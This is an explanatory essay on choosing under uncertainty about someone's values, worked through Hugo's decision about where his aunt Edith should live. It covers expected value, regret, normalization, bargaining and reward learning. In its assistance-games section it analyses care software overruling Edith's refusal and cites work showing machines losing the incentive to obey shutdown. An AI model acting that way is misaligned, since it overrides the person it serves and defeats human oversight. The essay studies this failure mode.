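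Advice from very capable AI systems could correct people's factual mistakes and bad reasoning. But people would choose their own advisers, and politicians already tend to pick advisers who share their outlook. People may also not want to follow good advice. For example, you might suspect that after centuries of ethical reflection you would no longer see why your partner's interests should count for more than a stranger's, but you would probably go on favoring your partner anyway.

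Growing wealth might help with motivation, since people who have everything they want for themselves can afford to be generous. The evidence so far is discouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

People who never agree may still be able to trade. Suppose one group would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while another wants as many happy beings as possible. If the second group takes all the other galaxies within reach, both get almost everything they want. Trade achieves much less if both groups want every galaxy for incompatible purposes. A group could also leave everyone worse off by threatening to create what another group hates. Moorhouse and MacAskill still think partial agreement combined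 with trade is the most likely way to reach a very good future.

They also list "blockers" that could prevent good conditions from arising. Humanity might die out, competition might shape the future without anybody choosing it, people might adopt false ideas that spread easily and are hard to correct, or an early decision might be impossible to reverse. If any of these happened, Vera and Sam might never agree, even though they would have agreed with enough time.

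### Evidence from shorter reflection

Nobody can observe a thousand years of thought, so researchers have to rely on things they can measure now that may indicate how it would end. Each of these proxies requires an assumption connecting it to the longer process, usually that whatever happens over a weekend or a career would continue.

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people read balanced briefing papers, discuss them in small moderated groups, and answer the same questions before and after. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend to discuss five political issues. Compared with a control group's, their views on policies that divided the two parties became much less polarized. But in 2013, Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean compared people's rankings before and after several of these polls and found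 that agreement didn't generally increase. The rankings did fit better on a single scale, such as from less public spending to more, where each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. So discussion can help people see what they disagree about without ending the disagreement. And since everyone in a poll reads the same papers, even complete agreement would fit the bottom row of the table about novels and philosophy.

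AI systems can now lead such discussions. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question, a language model drafted a statement for the group, and the model revised it after the members criticized it. Participants preferred the model's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, the researchers had trained the system to write statements that group members would endorse, and Vera and Sam could both endorse "people should be free to choose how much variety they want" without changing their minds about the repeated day.

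Professional philosophers spend years thinking about questions like these. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 of them in 2020. About 32% accepted or leaned towards theories based on duties, 31% towards theories based on consequences, and 37% towards theories based on virtues. They agreed much more about the experience machine, which 77% would refuse and 13% would enter. Long training hasn't produced agreement on a general theory. But philosophers gain recognition by disagreeing with each other, and a single survey can't show whether they are coming to agree.

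In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman published a study of whether people's moral conclusions depend on the order in which they consider cases. They showed philosophers and other people pairs of moral puzzles in different orders. In one pair, participants judged whether you may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether you may push someone in front of it to save the five. The order changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and it also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the puzzles or said they already had a stable opinion. Making people pause and consider other versions of the case didn't reduce the effects either.

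These results bear most directly on Vera's position, since people who saw the same cases in a different order ended up with different principles. But these results cover only a few minutes of thought. The influence of the first case might fade after someone has considered hundreds of others, or the principles they formed early might shape how they see every later case.

Researchers could test whether the effect of a starting point fades by following two groups of students through a year-long ethics course. One group would begin with cases and the other with general principles, and they would swap halfway through. If the groups' views still differed at the end, the starting point would have had an effect that months of study didn't remove. If the gap had shrunk steadily, that would be some evidence that both orders lead to the same views, at least for students who had the same teachers.

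## How to choose while such a question stays open

Hugo has to decide where his aunt Edith will live. A stroke has left her unable to explain what she wants, and though she can still say yes or no, she sometimes mixes the two up. Before the stroke she kept to herself but often complained of being lonely. Hugo thinks there is a 60% chance that she mainly wants company (hypothesis A) and a 40% chance that she mainly wants quiet (hypothesis B). He scores three options by how good each would be for her:

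| Option | If A is true | If B is true |
|---|---|---|
| X: a lively residential home | 10 | 0 |
| Y: her own house, with a visiting carer | 0 | 10 |
| Z: a flat in a small sheltered block | 7 | 7 |

Hugo could act on the more probable hypothesis and choose X. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, discuss this rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, the problem that most of this research addresses. One difficulty is that its answer depends on how finely Hugo divides the hypotheses. If he splits A into "wants her old friends" and "wants new people", at 30% each, B becomes the most probable hypothesis, and under this rule he should choose Y. The rule also ignores how much Edith would lose if he were wrong.

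Two better-known rules take the losses into account. Expected value weights each score by the probability of its hypothesis, which gives 6 for X, 4 for Y and 7 for Z. The other rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available under the same hypothesis. The largest regret is 10 for X, 10 for Y and 3 for Z, so both rules choose Z.

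Multiplying B's scores by ten gives X, Y and Z scores of 0, 100 and 70. The new scores describe the same preferences, because the unit of a cardinal scale is arbitrary. But the expected values become 6, 40 and 32.2, the largest regrets become 100, 10 and 30, and both rules now choose Y.

To use either rule, Hugo has to know how a point under B compares with a point under A, though a rough answer may be enough. If one B point is worth k A points, Z has the highest expected value for any k between about 0.64 and 3.5, and the regret rule selects Z for any k between 0.3 and about 3.3. But Edith's choices can't give him even a rough answer, because B predicts the same choices whatever k is.

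### Putting the hypotheses on one scale

One proposal is to score the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1 under every hypothesis. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers this equal-range rule for people whose values will change, such as someone deciding whether to become a parent. He objects with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining worse horrors. Under the rule, each new horror gets the score of 0 and raises the score of everything above it, including a lemon ice cream, even though imagining torture doesn't make the ice cream more valuable.

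Hugo would have the same problem if he added an option W, moving Edith abroad, which scores 5 under A and −90 under B. B's scores would then span 100 points, so the rule would shrink them to a tenth of their size. The expected values would become 9.6 for X, 4 for Y and about 8.1 for Z, and Hugo would switch from Z to X even though he was never going to choose W.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives a more extreme example. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If both theories are given equal ranges of value, the lie is as bad on the second theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the first,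 so she should tell the truth and let her family die.

The article proposes equalizing the variance instead, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. This average weights each option by how likely the decision-maker was, before she had any evidence, to face it. If W had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming up and the other three options were equally likely, equalizing the variance would shrink B's scores by about a fifth, and Hugo would stay with Z.

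The argument for equal variance is that it gives equally probable hypotheses equal influence. But applying it separately to each decision can produce circular preferences. When there are only two options, the rule makes the gap between them the same size under every hypothesis, so it becomes a vote weighted by probability. Suppose three equally probable hypotheses rank the options X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two to one. The article therefore recommends using one scale for all the decisions a person might ever face, but admits that she would often have little idea how to work it out.

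The article also discusses a more basic objection, that nobody can be unfair to a theory. It replies that equal say still stops a theory with tiny probability and enormous stakes from deciding everything, and may be the best we can do if there is no fact about how theories compare. That reply is weaker in Hugo's case. If the wrong place would leave Edith mildly bored under A but miserable under B, he should give B more weight, and a rule that gives the two hypotheses equal say erases that difference.

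A third approach looks for fixed points, outcomes that matter equally under both hypotheses. Pettigrew takes the idea from Jacob Ross, who suggested it for moral theories in 2006, and tests it on Aneri, who would come to value conformity more if she joined the police. A full description of any outcome includes her job, and she would come to value every outcome in which she is a police officer more than she does now. So although she might say that chocolate and vanilla ice cream matter as much to her as ever, the outcomes in which she eats them as a police officer are not fixed points. The difference that chocolate makes when everything else is equal can stay the same.

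A shared difference like this fixes the unit but leaves the zero open. That is enough for Hugo, because adding a constant to all of B's scores raises the expected value of X, Y and Z equally. Aneri needs the zero too, since her choice of job affects which values she will have, and each set of values could have its own constant. Pettigrew's answer is to have her compare a change in how much she likes one life with the gap she now sees between two lives. She might judge, for example, that her liking for a life in the police would grow by as much as she now prefers that life with chocolate to the same life with vanilla. Two such judgments fix both the unit and the zero. Hugo would need them too if living among lively people might turn Edith into someone who loves company.

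The weak point is finding the shared difference. Hugo might assume that Edith cares equally about relief from her back pain under both hypotheses, but this is an identifying assumption, and the choice of one can decide the result. *Statistical normalization methods* compares a theory that values a population's total happiness with one that values its average happiness. The total theory dominates nearly every real decision about population size if we assume the two theories agree about worlds with one person, while the average theory dominates if we assume they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

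### Choosing without a common unit

Hugo can rule out some options without comparing units. He can drop a noisy flat that scores 6 under A and 5 under B, because it is worse than Z under both hypotheses. He can also drop an option that scores 4 under both, even if Z isn't available, because tossing a coin between X and Y gives an average of 5 under each. The same caution led us to rely only on rankings that hold in every frame.

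It rarely leaves just one option. X, Y and Z all remain, because X and Y are each best under one hypothesis and Z is never worst. Each hypothesis Hugo adds can only save more options. If he took seriously the perfectly anti-rational account of Edith, on which she wants the opposite of whatever she seems to want, he could rule out almost nothing.

Another approach is to plan for the worst case among the hypotheses that fit the evidence. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study programs that try to learn a person's reward function from what she does or which options she prefers. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the data and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead keep the whole set R of reward functions that fit, and choose the action x that solves

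minimize over x: the maximum over r in R of L(r, x),

where L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward function. When the task is to choose a plan, the loss is regret, so this is the regret rule applied to every reward function in the set.

In an example of the method, a simulated person called Alice likes balls, squares and triangles to different degrees. A program has to estimate how much she prefers a route that always turns right to one that always turns left. The true answer is 0.39, but six pieces of evidence about her preferences leave every answer from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82, whereas an arbitrary pick from the range could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

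The example also shows that a worst-case guarantee may be worth little. The range includes negative numbers, so the program can't tell which route Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that in such cases someone has to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee. As we saw with the smoker, a helper who assumes nothing about how a person pursues her goals can't guarantee a regret below half the maximum.

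The rule still depends on units. Hugo's regret rule switched from Z to Y when B's scores grew. Lazzati and Metelli require every reward to lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much can be at stake under any hypothesis. The rule also ignores probabilities. If Hugo were 99% sure that Edith wanted company, the regret rule would still choose Z, although X would have an expected value of 9.9.

### When is it worth waiting?

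Hugo may not have to decide for good today. Suppose he can arrange a trial month in the residential home and watch how Edith reacts. If the trial were certain to show which hypothesis is true, he could then choose X or Y accordingly and score 10 either way. That is 3 points more than Z, so the trial would be worth having if it cost her less than 3 points in disruption. A less reliable trial is worth less:

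| How often the trial points to the true hypothesis | His choice if it points to A | His choice if it points to B | Expected score | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Z | Z | 7 | 0 |
| 70% | X | Z | 7.42 | 0.42 |
| 80% | X | Y | 8 | 1 |
| 100% | X | Y | 10 | 3 |

If the trial is 60% accurate, it has no value, because Hugo would choose Z whatever the result. If it is 80% accurate, a result that supports A raises A's probability from 60% to about 86%, so X is worth 8.6, which is more than Z. If Edith would lose half a point by spending the month on the trial, it is worth running at 80% accuracy but not at 70%.

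He can calculate the value of keeping an option open in the same way. Say he moves Edith into Z now and will learn within a year which hypothesis is true. If he keeps her house, he can then move her to whichever place suits her and score 10. If he sells it, he can still move her to X if she wants company, but she'll have to stay in Z if she wants quiet, so he can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8. Keeping the house is worth up to 1.2 points, before he counts the cost of heating it or of moving her twice.

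These calculations use the scores in the first table, so they need a common unit as much as expected value does. They also assume that the evidence can be obtained, which is sometimes false. Purchases can't show whether each extra loaf matters less to a shopper, so somebody who delays a decision until they do will wait forever and lose by the delay. The trial could also change the preference it is meant to measure, because a month among talkative neighbours might give Edith a taste for company.

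### Machines that ask first

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan proposed building this kind of uncertainty into machines. In their model, now usually called an assistance game, a person and a machine both aim at what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and learns from her behaviour. In a follow-up paper, they argued that such a machine has a reason to let the person switch it off, because her decision to do so is evidence that it was about to do something she didn't want.

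Suppose software manages Edith's care and can move her to the residential home, leave her where she is, or ask her first and do as she says. Compared with leaving her, the move is worth 10 points if it suits her and −10 if it doesn't. Let p be the probability that it suits her, and e the chance that she gives the wrong answer. The expected scores are then

move her without asking: 20p − 10

ask first: 10p − 10e

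With p at 60% and e at 20%, moving Edith without asking is worth 2 and asking is worth 4, so the software asks. As long as the move looks more likely to help than to harm, asking is better exactly when e is below 1 − p, so the software should defer to Edith only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

That policy is reasonable if the software's probabilities are sound, but it can fail if the software's model of Edith is wrong. Suppose the model includes her possible desire for company and safety but not her attachment to the house where she raised her children. Every lonely evening and every stumble on the stairs then counts in favour of moving her. Once p reaches 99%, the software will attribute her "no" to the stroke and overrule her if there is more than a 1% chance that she mixes up yes and no. Ryan Carey made this objection in 2018, with examples in which errors in a machine's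 set of possible reward functions remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

The machine could ask for permission regardless of its estimates, but that would be a separate rule, which doesn't follow from the uncertainty. A wrong list would mislead Hugo too, under any of the rules in this section. But he at least might notice that Edith keeps refusing and wonder what he has left out.

### A parliament of hypotheses

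The last proposal uses bargaining instead of a common unit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report that Nick Bostrom and others suggested imagining a parliament in which delegates represent the competing moral theories. Hugo could imagine one delegate for A and one for B, with influence in proportion to the probabilities of A and B.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the idea precise with a solution that the mathematician John Nash gave for bargaining between people. Let d be the score each delegate gets if they fail to agree. They should then choose the option that maximizes

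(score under A − d under A)^0.6 × (score under B − d under B)^0.4.

If both score 0 when they fail to agree, the product is 0 for X and Y and 7 for Z, so Z wins. Multiplying B's scores by ten multiplies every product by the same number, about 2.5, so Z still wins. Unlike expected value and regret, this rule doesn't require Hugo to compare units.

He does have to stipulate what happens if the delegates fail to agree, since they are imaginary and there is no fact about it. Suppose Edith would then stay in her house. The delegate for quiet already has the full 10 points and would lose by accepting anything else, so the answer becomes Y. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider picking one delegate at random to decide alone, where each delegate's chance equals the probability of their hypothesis. The starting scores are then 6 and 4, and Z is again the best of the three options.

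The rule can also lead to strange lotteries. If Hugo were 90% sure that Edith wanted company, and the starting scores were 0, he would have to draw lots, with a two-thirds chance of X and a one-third chance of Z. If he maximized expected value, he would choose X. It is hard to see what Edith gains from the lottery, though it would make sense as a concession to a second person.

The result can also change with how many decisions the delegates settle at once. If where Edith lives matters most under A and how she spends her days matters most under B, the delegates could trade concessions, which they can't do if Hugo treats each decision separately. Because the rule ignores units, it can't give B extra weight even when Hugo has good reason to think more is at stake under B. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected value.

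A simpler version divides resources instead of bargaining over each choice. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores giving each theory's representative a share of the person's resources in proportion to her confidence in the theory. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor torn between global health and the distant future, who might give 60% of her donations to global health. Money is easy to divide this way, but living arrangements can be harder. Edith could spend 60% of each year in the residential home and 40% in her own house, but constant moving might not suit her under either hypothesis.

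Any compromise also needs an option like Z. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements with opposed views about wild nature and equal chances of controlling the future. A deal might guarantee each movement 60% of what it wants, which is better than a 50% chance of everything. But if the value a movement got rose with the square of its resources, half the resources would give it only a quarter of the value, so it would rather fight. Similarly, if Z scored only 4 under both hypotheses, a lottery with a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of Y would do better than Z under A and no worse under B.

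### Which compromises seem fair?

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people prefer the option with the highest total benefit across groups or the one with the highest product of the groups' benefits, as in Nash's solution. They asked American adults to choose the best compromise between three equally large groups. In one example, one proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two of the groups and $1 for the third, while another cuts it by $51 for everyone. The first has the higher total ($203 against $153), but the second has the higher product.

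When the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only numbers chose the higher product in 116 of 216 answers, the higher total in 37, and a third proposal in the rest. When the researchers added charts, between 145 and 165 of the 216 answers favoured the product, even with a chart designed to make the totals easy to compare. People also preferred the product to a rule based only on the worst-off group. However, the numbers alone seem to have confused many participants. When the total and the product agreed, only 56 of 132 answers without charts picked the proposal that both rules favoured.

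Moore and colleagues note that the product ranks these proposals in the same order as the sum of their logarithms. So the answers are consistent with participants wanting a deal that every group could accept, but also with participants adding up the benefits while assuming that the first $51 matters more to a patient than the next $50.

The study is also about groups of real people, who all have to live with the result. Moore and colleagues suggest researchers could use their methods to study conflicts within one person, but Hugo's problem differs from those too. A group that saves $1 while the others save $101 has reason to complain, whereas if Edith wants company and Hugo sends her to the lively home, nobody who wanted quiet has been denied it.
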